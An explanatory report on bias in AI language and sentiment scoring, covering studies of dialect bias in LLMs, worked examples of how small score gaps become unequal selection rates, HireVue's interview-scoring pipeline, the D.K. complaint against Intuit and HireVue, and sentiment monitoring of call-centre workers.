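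Harvey and colleagues object that the paired tweets differ in more than dialect. The workers who wrote the standard versions had instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and they often removed swear words without being asked. More than 10% of the originals have more swear words than their standard versions. Swearing or informality may therefore explain part of the effect.

This objection casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the overall finding. Hofmann and colleagues got similar results with unpaired tweets, where nobody had edited the standard English. They also examined eight features of the dialect separately, such as "finna" for "about to", and each evoked the stereotypes.

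*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) instead used Wikipedia articles, where swearing is much less of a problem. The researchers took 50 articles in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and paired each with a standard German translation that a native speaker had checked. Ten LLMs then compared the writers of the two versions. In one task they assigned adjectives to the writers, and in another they made decisions, such as which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker.

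The bias scores run from -1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and 1 means the model always followed the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for associating dialect with words like "uneducated". It scored 0.91 for the decisions about education and jobs, which means it followed the stereotype more than 95% of the time. To check whether the models were only reacting to odd spelling, Bui and colleagues added random errors to the standard texts. They produced less bias than dialect did on every trait except friendliness. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Some scores were close to 1 partly because the models had to choose between two writers, which can turn a slight preference into the same choice every time. This wouldn't happen if the models rated each writer separately.

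A later study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), found much smaller effects. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download, on 260 statements in four varieties of English. They measured the probability the models gave to adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady" as descriptions of the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, African American English raised the log-probability of negative adjectives by an average of 0.154, making them about 17% more likely, and lowered that of positive adjectives by an average of 0.117, making them about 11% less likely.

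Abdullah and Orji also replaced the statements with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue, and even these shifted the probabilities. The effects of dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effects of these preferences. The consistency of the dialect effects is better evidence, since African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives for roommates in all ten models. But the original statements come from the same collection of paired tweets that Harvey and colleagues criticise, so swearing may also contribute to these effects.

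The results for Nigeria are harder to interpret. Nigerian Pidgin, a widely spoken everyday variety, made both negative and positive adjectives more likely. For roommates, the probabilities of "loud" and "quiet" rose by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. Standard Nigerian English made negative adjectives less likely than standard American English, so the models don't simply penalise every variety from Nigeria. An LLM wrote both sets of Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. The study measured probabilities, not decisions, so it can't show how many people would miss out on a flat.

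### Real difference or error

A gap in scores between groups doesn't prove that a classifier is wrong, because some groups may really feel or express more positive sentiment than others. Men's and women's reviews may differ in this way, as may the language of people with and without depression. Dorn and colleagues found that predicted anger was higher in Los Angeles neighbourhoods with more African American residents (correlation 0.27). This could mean that people there had more to be angry about, that the classifiers misread their dialect, or both.

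Labels from readers who know the dialect can separate real differences in anger from classifier error. Suppose these readers find anger in 20 of 100 tweets in standard English and 30 of 100 tweets in dialect. A classifier that detects all the angry tweets but has SpanEmo's false-alarm rates would also flag 25% of the 80 non-angry standard tweets (20) and 60% of the 70 non-angry dialect tweets (42). In total, it would flag 40 standard tweets and 72 dialect tweets. Of that 32-point gap, 10 points would be real and 22 would be error. The same people should label both sets of tweets, because otherwise a difference between the annotators could look like a difference between the writers.

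A company can score both a human transcript and the software's transcript of the same phone call. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the error comes from speech recognition.

Readers can judge only what a text expresses, which may not be what the writer felt, so the company has to ask customers how they felt. It could have them rate their satisfaction and then compare the sentiment scores of people from different groups who gave the same rating. Any gap between the groups can't come from a difference in reported satisfaction. But groups may use rating scales differently too, and the diner who called a good meal "not horrible" might also give it four stars where somebody else would give five. The company can therefore also check records that don't depend on anyone's choice of words, such as delivery times or whether the customer came back.

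The most direct test is to have the same people describe the same experience twice, once in dialect and once in standard English. Their feelings are the same both times, so a consistent gap in scores must come from their wording or from how the classifier handles it. Whether that gap is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A reserved customer's message has a cooler tone, so a lower score is correct if the company wants to measure tone but wrong if it wants to measure the customer's satisfaction.

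## How a small score gap becomes an unequal outcome

The largest average gender gap in the 2018 test was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open whether a gap that small matters, because the answer depends on how people use the scores. A manager who glances at a monthly average will probably never notice it, but an employer who takes only the highest scorers can cut one group's chance of selection by almost a third.

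### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. An employer uses a classifier to score cover letters from two groups, A and B, whose letters are equally positive. Group A's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.15. The classifier takes 0.03 off the score of every letter from group B, so B's average is 0.47, which is 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2 standard deviations below A's.

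For a group with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the share scoring above a cut-off *c* is

1 − Φ((*c* − *m*) / *s*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its average. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

Suppose the employer sets the cut-off at 0.50, which half of group A passes. This cut-off is (0.50 − 0.47) / 0.15 = 0.2 standard deviations above group B's mean, so 1 − Φ(0.2) = 42.1% of group B passes. The ratio of the two selection rates is 42.1 / 50 = 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

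Now suppose the employer sets the cut-off so that only the top 10% of group A passes. That cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above A's average, at 0.50 + 1.28 × 0.15 = 0.692. It is (0.692 − 0.47) / 0.15 = 1.48 standard deviations above B's average, so 1 − Φ(1.48) = 6.9% of group B passes. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.69, well below four-fifths, though the classifier and the score gap have not changed.

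The ratio falls at the strict cut-off because a larger share of the people in group B who should have passed lose out. Those who lose out would have passed by less than 0.03. At the lenient cut-off, they are 7.9% of the group, out of the 50% who should have passed, or about one in six. At the strict cut-off, they are 3.1% of the group, out of the 10% who should have passed, or nearly one in three. With this gap, the ratio drops below 0.8 once the employer takes less than about 36% of group A.

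The result also depends on the spread of the scores. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, tabulate the same calculation for many gaps and cut-offs. If the standard deviation were 0.30, the gap of 0.03 would be only 0.1 standard deviations, and the ratio at the top-10% cut-off would be 0.84. If the standard deviation were 0.075, the ratio would be 0.46. A buyer can therefore learn very little from the size of the gap on the original scale without knowing the spread.

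Some gaps are too small to matter much. The race gaps in the 2018 test were closer to 0.01, and in this example a gap of 0.01 gives a ratio of 0.89 at the strict cut-off.

### Adding other evidence

Sentiment may be only part of an applicant's total score. Suppose it counts for 30% and a work test for 70%. The test scores have the same spread as the sentiment scores and no gap between the groups. They are also independent of sentiment, so people who do well on one are no more likely to do well on the other.

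The gap in the total is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.06. The standard deviation of the total is √(0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.76, which is below 1 because high scores on one part often coincide with middling scores on the other. The gap is therefore 0.06 / 0.76 = 0.079 standard deviations. A cut-off that passes the top 10% of group A passes 1 − Φ(1.28 + 0.079) = 8.7% of group B, so the ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's rises from 0.69 to 0.87.

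Dilution shrinks a gap less than many people expect. With equal weights, two scores with gaps of 0.2 and 0 produce a total with a gap of 0.2 / √2 = 0.14, and the ratio is 0.77. The gap is larger than the average of 0.1 because the total also has less spread than its parts. Sackett and colleagues report that many of their colleagues assume the total's gap is just that average, which would give a passable ratio of 0.84.

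The recovery to 0.87 also depends on the work test behaving as described. If the test has its own gap of 0.2 against group B, the gap in the total is 0.26, larger than the gap in either part, and the ratio falls to 0.61. If the test marks almost everyone between 70 and 75, it hardly separates them, and sentiment decides much of the ranking whatever its official weight. For example, if test scores have a third of the spread of sentiment scores, weighting the test at 70% brings the ratio back only to 0.75. If the test itself is fair, a positive correlation between the two parts makes the gap in the total slightly smaller.

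### Equal averages, unequal spread

Group B can lose out even when its average score is exactly right. For example, speech recognition errors can bunch a group's scores around neutral without changing their average.

Suppose both groups average 0.50, but group B's standard deviation is 0.12, 80% of group A's. The top-10% cut-off is still 0.692. It is (0.692 − 0.50) / 0.12 = 1.60 standard deviations above group B's average, so 1 − Φ(1.60) = 5.5% of group B scores above it. The ratio of selection rates is 0.55, which is worse than with the gap in averages. An audit that compared only averages would show no difference between the groups.

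The table gives group B's pass rate at three cut-offs, with its ratio to group A's in brackets.

| Share of group A that passes | B scores 0.03 lower | The same gap, with sentiment at 30% of the total | Same average, B's spread 0.8 of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% (0.96) | 88.5% (0.98) | 94.5% (1.05) |
| 50% | 42.1% (0.84) | 46.9% (0.94) | 50.0% (1.00) |
| 10% | 6.9% (0.69) | 8.7% (0.87) | 5.5% (0.55) |

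Compression leaves fewer members of group B with very low or very high scores. This helps the group when an employer rejects only the lowest scores, but hurts it when the employer accepts only the highest. If B's scores are both compressed and 0.03 too low, 3.2% of its members pass the strict cut-off, less than a third of A's rate.

The two errors have opposite effects on alerts, which flag the lowest scores. An alert that flags the lowest-scoring 10% of group A will flag 14.0% of group B if B's scores are 0.03 too low, but only 5.5% if they are compressed.

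### When real scores don't fit the bell curve

Sentiment scores often cluster at a few values. VADER gives exactly 0 to any text that contains none of its words, and an LLM asked to rate applicants from 1 to 10 may give nearly all of them a 7 or an 8. A small shift in a group's scores then moves nobody across some cut-offs but a large part of the group across others, so an employer should count the people who pass instead of relying on the formula.

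The example also subtracts the same 0.03 from everyone in group B, whereas real errors vary from person to person. Errors that vary widely can spread B's scores out instead of compressing them. If B's standard deviation were 1.1 times A's and their averages were equal, 12.2% of group B would pass the top-10% cut-off. But many of them would pass only because an error raised their score, while better applicants from the same group would miss out.

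In a test on recorded mock interviews with 511 students, the formula overstated the harm to men. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, trained a model on the students' words, voices and faces to predict how hireable human raters would find them. The raters had scored women 0.11 standard deviations higher than men, and the model's predictions widened this gap to 0.37. When the researchers selected the top 10%, the ratio of men's selection rate to women's was 1.0 with the human ratings and 0.70 with the predictions. The formula would have given about 0.8 and 0.5, which is the right direction but too low in both cases. In a group this small, though, the difference between 1.0 and 0.70 amounts to about four men.

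The gap may have widened partly because the raters used the whole scale from 1 to 7, while the predictions ran only from about 3 to 6. Booth and colleagues note that a narrower range makes the same gap larger in standard deviations. A model that scores everybody near the middle can therefore turn a modest difference between groups into a large one in the ranking.

### Several screens in a row

An applicant often has to pass more than one screen. Suppose the employer scores the cover letter and then a recorded interview, each time with the lenient cut-off that half of group A passes, and that the two scores are independent. Then 25% of group A passes both screens (0.50 × 0.50), compared with 17.7% of group B (0.421 × 0.421). The ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's is 0.84 on each screen, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but 0.71 across both, which does not. A third screen of the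 same kind would lower the ratio to 0.60.

*Fair Pipelines* (2017) sets out when the ratios multiply in this way for qualified applicants. The second stage's ratio must be calculated from the qualified people who passed the first, because they may differ from the original applicants. If the second screen reuses the first score with the same cut-off, everyone who passed once will pass again and the ratio stays at 0.84. Most real screens fall between these cases, since a person who writes in a dialect probably speaks it in the interview too.

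The order of the screens also matters. Sackett and colleagues modelled a process that keeps half the applicants at each of two stages. Two of the four tests had large score gaps between white and Black applicants, and the other two had smaller gaps. Using the tests with large gaps first gave a ratio of 0.45, against 0.39 for the reverse order, with almost no difference in the expected job performance of the people selected. They warn against generalizing from this result because the best order depends on the tests and the applicants.

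Checking each stage separately can miss how gaps multiply across stages, and also how one stage's choices affect the next. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, give the example of a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. A person's chance of promotion then depends on who else the company hired. They prove that two stages, each fair by itself, can combine into a process with any degree of unfairness.

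Companies screen employees for promotion repeatedly over the years. *Insidious Nonetheless* (2021) builds on a 1996 simulation in which small gender biases in performance reviews alone produced a gender imbalance at the top of a company. Only people who passed one round could compete in the next, so the imbalance carried forward.

### One vendor, many employers

Applying to several employers has the opposite effect, because an applicant needs only one of them to say yes. The next table uses the strict cut-off, which 10% of group A and 6.9% of group B pass, and assumes that employers' scores are independent of each other.

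| Applications | A passes at least once | B passes at least once | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 41.0% | 30.1% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 51.2% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 87.8% | 76.2% | 0.87 |

More applications bring the ratio closer to 1, but group B makes up a growing share of the people who still haven't passed anywhere. After 20 applications, 23.8% of group B are in that position, compared with 12.2% of group A.

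If all the employers use the same score and cut-off, each applicant either gets an interview everywhere or is rejected everywhere, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out. The first row therefore applies however many applications a person sends.

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants using online games rather than their language. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied for four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10% from all four, and among those who applied for ten, 4% from all ten. Both rates were higher than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation of wider applications, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of rejection from every position below 0.1%,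 compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Most of these employers used different models, but pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them many times. Combining the employers' results hid differences between them. Across all positions, Black applicants' recommendation rate was 90% of white applicants', which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of the positions that the researchers could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and Black applicants sent a quarter of their applications to those positions.

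Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found that rejections did look independent. The comparison probably overstates the vendor's effect, because the experimenters made their applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak one will get repeated rejections even from employers that decide independently.

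Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on the list, so rejection by one employer doesn't mean rejection by all. Shared software shuts out more people only if every employer keeps a fixed cut-off and leaves jobs unfilled. This is a fair criticism of the table above, which counts people who pass a screen, not people who get a job. It applies less to an early screen with a fixed cut-off, like the one pymetrics used, or to alerts and loans, which may not be limited to a fixed number.

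Even when the number of jobs is fixed, the software affects who gets them. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model in which each employer's score for an applicant is the applicant's true merit plus that employer's own random error. As the number of employers grows, the chance that only the best applicants get jobs approaches 100%, because some employer is likely to notice a good applicant whom others have underrated. A single vendor could in principle get the same benefit by combining many different algorithms into one score, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical.

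Errors average out in this way only if they differ from one employer to the next. If every classifier lowers group B's scores by 0.03, the group does no better with ten vendors than with one. Name biases in recent LLMs vary in direction between models and tasks, so using several models might cancel some of them. This is less likely to work for dialect bias, since all ten models in Abdullah and Orji's test were harsher on roommates who used African American English.

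## Sentiment and language scoring in recruitment

Hiring software that analyses language usually scores skills, such as communication or teamwork, and seldom reports a sentiment score. Sentiment can still affect the result, because an applicant who describes a difficult project cheerfully may seem more adaptable than one who describes it flatly. Most public information about these products comes from the companies that sell them, and few outside studies have checked it.

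### Where employers use language scoring

The clearest example of a sentiment-like hiring score comes from Autoview, a video interview product made by the assessment company Aspiring Minds. In *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) used an experimental version that averaged scores for "positive emotion", "composure" and "engagement". Autoview scored social skills like these from facial expressions and the rhythm and intonation of speech. Separate models scored the applicant's words for workplace skills and job knowledge.

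Aspiring Minds was scoring millions of candidates' videos a year by then. But two of the five authors worked for the company, and the paper doesn't report whether any employer rejected people for a low "positive emotion" score.

Software also grades written answers. Aspiring Minds had a product that graded emails and essays for writing skill, not sentiment. Chat interviews are harder to assess from outside. HireVue, a large American vendor of video interviews, lists "conversational AI" among its products, but its public explanation of its scoring covers only interviews and games.

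The risk from LLM summaries of references is easier to describe than to document. An LLM that condenses three references might turn "quietly reliable" into "competent but unremarkable", and a recruiter who read only the summary would not know the wording had changed. This could happen to any applicant, but it would be a form of bias if it happened more often to one group.

### From a spoken answer to a score

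HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), which the company prepared with a consultancy and lawyers, is the most detailed public account of a commercial system. It describes three steps. Suppose an applicant answers a question about problem solving with, "Our supplier let us down the day before the launch, so I rang three others and we opened on time."

HireVue first sends the recording to Rev.ai, a speech recognition service, which transcribes it. In HireVue's own tests, Rev.ai's average word error rate for English in the United States was below 10%, compared with 15–25% for other services. The rate was between 7% and 10% for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. This gap between groups is much smaller than the one Koenecke and colleagues found in other companies' services in 2020, but HireVue gives no sample sizes. It also gives no error rates for deaf applicants or people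 with speech disabilities.

In the second step, a language model converts the transcript into numbers. HireVue started with Facebook's RoBERTa and trained it further on interview answers, making 19 versions, one for each competency HireVue can measure. The problem-solving version would turn the supplier answer into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. Unlike a lexicon, this model doesn't have to lower the answer's score for the phrase "let us down".

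The third step turns those numbers into a score. HireVue trained a statistical model on answers that people had rated on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert". Two or three people from a group of about 60 trained raters scored each answer. The training also penalised differences between demographic groups. Across all the competencies, the correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings averaged 0.69. Squaring this gives 0.48, so the software accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings.

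A typical assessment has four to six interview questions and two or three games. The employer can give some competencies more weight than others, and the recruiter's report compares each applicant with the job's other applicants. HireVue recommends showing tiers, such as top, middle and bottom, instead of numeric scores. It stresses that the employer makes the final decision and that applicants can ask for a person to rate their answers instead. But if a recruiter has time to watch only the top tier, the software has in effect rejected everyone else.

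None of these steps calculates a sentiment score, but one of HireVue's own tests suggests that positive wording may still help. Its staff remove phrases from an answer and measure how the score changes. "Handle change very easily" was important for the adaptability score. An applicant who tends to understate things might describe the same behaviour as "I got used to it", and HireVue doesn't report whether that would score lower.

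HireVue also argues that small differences between groups are likely to produce very similar pass rates. This is true when the cut-off is lenient, but with a strict cut-off the same differences can produce pass rates that fail the four-fifths rule. HireVue checks each model for adverse impact before an employer uses it and has commissioned outside audits, one of which concluded that the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness, but its statement doesn't include the size of the remaining gaps. After a system is in use, HireVue can check it only if the employer supplies demographic data, and these checks usually happen once a year.

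### Words, voices and faces

HireVue's software used to analyse faces too. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about this to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments. In a 2025 statement, it also ruled out analysing tone of voice, body language and the applicant's surroundings. Older help pages that mention these inputs describe an earlier version of the product.

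The researchers who ran the test on 511 students also compared these inputs in a larger study, *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021). They recruited 733 people, mostly students, who each recorded answers to six interview questions. Several research assistants rated how hireable each person seemed. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women with almost the same average rating, so that any large gender gap in the results would come from the models.

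They trained one model on the applicants' words, one on vocal features such as loudness, one on facial expressions and movement, and a fourth on all of these. The word features included counts from LIWC, a program that sorts words into categories such as emotion. The visual features included estimates of how positive or negative a face looked. The table shows the average results over 100 runs.

| Input | Correlation with human ratings | Extra accuracy for women | Ratio of selection rates (top 10%) |
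|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The second column of figures is the correlation for women minus the correlation for men. Adding voices and faces to the words raised accuracy by only 0.01 but more than doubled this gap. The visual model was both the least accurate and the most uneven. Words alone gave the best balance of the four, although even they contained enough information to guess a person's gender fairly well. (Booth and colleagues also tried removing that information, which made the predictions less accurate.)

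The selection-rate ratios need more caution because the top 10% is only 52 people and each ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one. Choosing 52 people at random would give an average ratio of about 0.82, not 1. The 0.87 for words is therefore no evidence of bias. The 0.76 for all three inputs isn't far from the chance average, and only the visual model's 0.52 is clearly below it.

These results support HireVue's decision to stop analyzing faces, but they cover only gender. Removing facial and tone analysis does not help people whose speech or dialect the software transcribes or scores incorrectly.

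### Whose ratings the software learns

HireVue says its scores closely resemble those of expert interviewers "but without the unconscious biases". That's hard to achieve with a model that learns from interviewers' ratings, because averaging several raters' scores can't remove a preference they share. The penalty for group differences helps only with the groups HireVue includes, and its published breakdown of the training sample has no figures for disability.

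Teodorescu and colleagues examined how much ratings depend on the rater. They showed 100 of Aspiring Minds' interviews with Indian applicants to 926 people in the United States and 1,133 in India. Each participant judged three applicants from text, audio or video, said how likely they would be to hire each one, and filled in questionnaires about their own personality and political attitudes. The analysis covered only the audio and video ratings.

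Ratings varied with traits of the raters that had nothing to do with how well an applicant answered. In both countries, people who relied more on their feelings gave higher ratings, and so did people who considered their own culture superior. Other effects appeared in only one country. More patriotic Americans gave lower ratings, and Americans with more authoritarian views gave higher ones. In India, people who more strongly supported women's rights gave lower ratings.

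The difference between the countries may not be due to nationality, because the Indian participants worked full-time and had experience in human resources, while the Americans came from a general online pool. Only 317 of the Indian participants passed the attention checks. The researchers kept the other responses because the results were similar with and without them, but the failed checks are worrying in a study of how carefully people judge.

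The paper's claim that AI corrects these human biases is weaker still. Teodorescu and colleagues subtracted each human rating from the AI score for the same applicant, then showed that the raters' traits had the opposite effect on this difference from their effect on the ratings. The subtraction guarantees that result, because if patriotic raters give lower ratings, the difference will be higher even if the software gives every applicant the same score.

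In a separate test of the software, the researchers rejected the lowest-scoring third of applicants and compared the result with human judgements. Overall accuracy was similar for men and women, but the results favoured women on two common measures of fairness. One of these, equal opportunity, compares how often the software passes the men and women whom human raters would also pass. The differences shrank as the cut-off became more lenient.

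Vendors also remove some disagreement among raters before training. HireVue re-scored or discarded answers on which its raters differed widely, and Aspiring Minds dropped raters whose scores didn't correlate well enough with the others'. This filters out careless work and makes the labels more consistent, but it could also remove the scores of the only rater who understood an applicant's dialect.

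### Software compared with recruiters

Supporters of automated scoring argue that human interviewers are biased too, and less consistent than software. The best test of this argument so far is a field experiment led from Monash University in Australia and reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026). Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They used a commercial interview platform whose software scores only transcripts. They don't name the platform, but their description of it closely matches HireVue's.

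The software and four professional recruiters independently scored the same 1,019 applicants using the same criteria. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, which gave them information that the software lacked. The table compares the resulting shortlists. The bottom row is calculated from the shares of men and women.

| | All interviewed | Recruiters' top 25% | Software's top 25% | Software's top 10% |
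|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% | 58% |
| Under-represented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic) | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |
| Men's selection rate divided by women's | – | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The table has no top 10% for the recruiters because they gave so many applicants the same score that their top 10% and top 25% were the same people.

The software's shortlists were more diverse than the recruiters', but they weren't neutral between men and women. Women's selection rate on the recruiters' shortlist was 84% of men's, above the 80% minimum set by the four-fifths rule. In the software's top 25%, men's selection rate was 65% of women's, which is below that minimum. This could be bias against men, or the women may have given better answers. Women were less likely than men to finish the interview, so those who did may have been unusually strong candidates.

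To test whether the software's or the recruiters' scores were more useful, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. Applicants whom the software scored one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. Among applicants who had been unemployed, the software's scores also predicted who found work, while the recruiters' scores did not.

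That's impressive for software that uses only a transcript, but both predictions were weak. The software's scores explained 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role, and the recruiters' explained 0.6%. A score could also predict who gets hired without measuring who would do the job well, if other employers' software gives high scores to the same style of answer. More than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used this platform.

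The researchers also found that the scores predicted outcomes about equally well for men and women. This is reassuring about accuracy, but it can't rule out a constant shift in one group's scores. If the software added the same bonus to every woman's score, the scores would still predict outcomes just as well within each group. To detect the bonus, the researchers would have to check whether men and women with the same score did equally well afterwards.

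The recruiters seem to have formed an early impression of each candidate and kept it. Their marks for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their marks for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the software. Their scores also varied with the time of day and became less predictive as the day went on.

Both sides of the experiment used a structured interview, with the same questions and scoring guide for everyone, so it doesn't compare software with an unstructured interview. An employer can get the benefits of structure without any AI, and having several recruiters score each answer separately might reduce the effect of first impressions. Software is better at applying one standard to thousands of people, but if that standard is wrong for a group, the software repeats the error each time it scores someone in that group.

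The format also affects who applies. Of the people invited to a recorded interview, 40% completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview. In a control group that only had to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Whether applicants expected a person or AI to assess them made little difference. In a separate survey of 606 people, those who imagined being invited to a recorded interview expected a less fair process and more competition. Recorded interviews could therefore make the applicant pool less diverse, even if the employer chooses a more diverse shortlist from it.

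### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The average applicant in the Monash experiment may have little in common with someone whose speech the software can't transcribe. In March 2025, Public Justice (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other organisations filed a complaint centred on this issue with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC. They filed it on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit.

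According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. first had problems with speech software several years earlier, while helping customers by phone. Intuit's software measured how closely she followed her scripts and gave her low scores because it misinterpreted her deaf accent, although her customer ratings were good. She says her supervisors told her nothing could be done about the measurement, and that Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. She still received annual bonuses and a promotion.

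In 2024 D.K. applied for a seasonal manager job at Intuit that required a HireVue video interview. She asked for a human captioner so she could follow the spoken questions. Intuit told her HireVue's software had subtitles, but she found no option to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August. An email the following month advised her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

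The complaint alleges that HireVue's software probably transcribed her badly and scored her lower as a result. It cites research in which speech recognition got an average of half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. That error rate is far higher than those HireVue publishes for its applicants in general. HireVue sends an answer to a human reviewer if the software detects too little content, but a long transcript full of wrong words might not trigger that check.

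HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit also denied the allegations, according to *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* (2025), a summary of the case by the law firm Fisher Phillips. If Intuit did not use such an assessment, the claim about automated scoring fails, but the claim about captions is unaffected.

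D.K. believed that the feedback email came from HireVue's automated analysis, partly because its language was generic. The advice does resemble HireVue's scale for communication, which rewards concise messages and attentive listening. But HireVue gives the same scale to recruiters who rate interviews themselves, so the email could equally reflect a person's judgement. The complaint doesn't include a score or transcript that would show whether the analysis or a person was the source.

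The evidence about the language model is also indirect. The ACLU cites a study of bias in sentiment classification and work on dialect by Hofmann and colleagues, but both tested general-purpose models. HireVue starts with a general-purpose model and trains it further for interviews, which could reduce the bias or preserve it. Public Justice lists no outcome on its page for the case, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*.

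Of the public evidence, D.K.'s case comes closest to linking automated language scoring with a particular rejection, but it doesn't involve a sentiment score. The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold, two other vendors of hiring software, aren't based on one either. To prove such a link, an applicant would need the transcript, the score, the cut-off and a record of what the recruiter did with them. D.K. asked Intuit for her personnel file in October 2024 and had received only a few documents by the time of the complaint. With so little access to the records, rejected applicants would struggle to discover biased scores even if they were common.

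## Customer feedback and the workers it rates

Hiring software scores applicants on their own words, but customer feedback software often uses a customer's words to score the worker who served them. A mistake can therefore harm the customer, whose complaint the company overlooks, or the worker, whose pay or shifts depend on the score.

The same mistake can affect the customer and the worker differently. If the software labels an angry call as neutral, the customer gets no apology but the worker keeps a good rating. The worker may lose a bonus if it labels a friendly call as angry, while the customer loses nothing.

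### From a call to a rating

Suppose a customer rings an online shop and says, "This is ridiculous, you've charged me twice again." The agent apologises and refunds the money, and the customer says, "Oh, brilliant, thank you." Speech recognition turns the call into text and marks who said what. A sentiment classifier then scores each remark, giving the complaint -0.7 and the thanks 0.8.

The agent's result depends on how the software combines these scores. The average, 0.05, suggests an indifferent call, while the final score, 0.8, suggests an excellent one. The lowest score, -0.7, might trigger an alert to a supervisor. An agent who mostly handles billing complaints will do far better if the company uses the final score. Some systems also score the agent's words, and a lexicon that counts "sorry" as negative would lower this agent's score for apologising.

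A dashboard then shows the average scores for each agent, team or month. The company can also use the scores to decide which customers to answer first or call back. A customer whose anger the software misses will then wait longer.

Written reviews go through the same steps, except speech recognition. The software may split a review by topic, so that "lovely waiter, cold soup" counts as praise for the staff and a complaint about the kitchen. If it gives the whole review one score, the complaint about the soup lowers the waiter's rating.

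Call-centre agents have the same problem, because many customers ring about something the agent didn't cause. In a South Korean survey reported by Lee (2026), 63.1% of call-centre workers had faced customer complaints about AI systems their workplaces introduced. A classifier may detect a customer's anger correctly and still give a misleading picture of the agent. Comparing agents only with colleagues who take the same kinds of call would reduce this problem.

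### What employers do with the scores

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain, which Pannini and Benassi (2026) report in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*. They found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance had their voices constantly recorded. They say this typically includes sentiment analysis, but the percentage only counts recording.

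They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said that sentiment-related metrics could change variable pay, the part that depends on performance, by up to 40%. For an agent who could earn a £200 monthly bonus, that would be up to £80. The 40% is a maximum and comes from interviews, not payroll records, so it doesn't show how much a typical agent gains or loses.

Some workers reported that their performance scores fell after the software arrived and that nobody explained why. Managers and developers usually told staff that the software analysed only the technical content of calls. Many representatives doubted this, and many suspected that the software could penalise accents or put neurodivergent staff at a disadvantage. Pannini and Benassi didn't test these suspicions, though speech recognition's poor record with accents makes the one about accents plausible. Scores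 could also have fallen because the software holds everyone to a stricter standard, as it scores every call and supervisors used to listen to only a sample.

Scoring every call has an advantage for workers, because their ratings no longer depend on which few calls a supervisor happened to hear. But it does not protect them from errors that recur in every call, such as those caused by an agent's accent.

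In some of the call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, but in others a review is hard to get and many managers seem to have little idea how the software works. Agents seemed to feel less negative about the software where scores were easier to challenge. Some union contracts also protect workers by restricting managers' use of performance data to discipline them, according to McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business.

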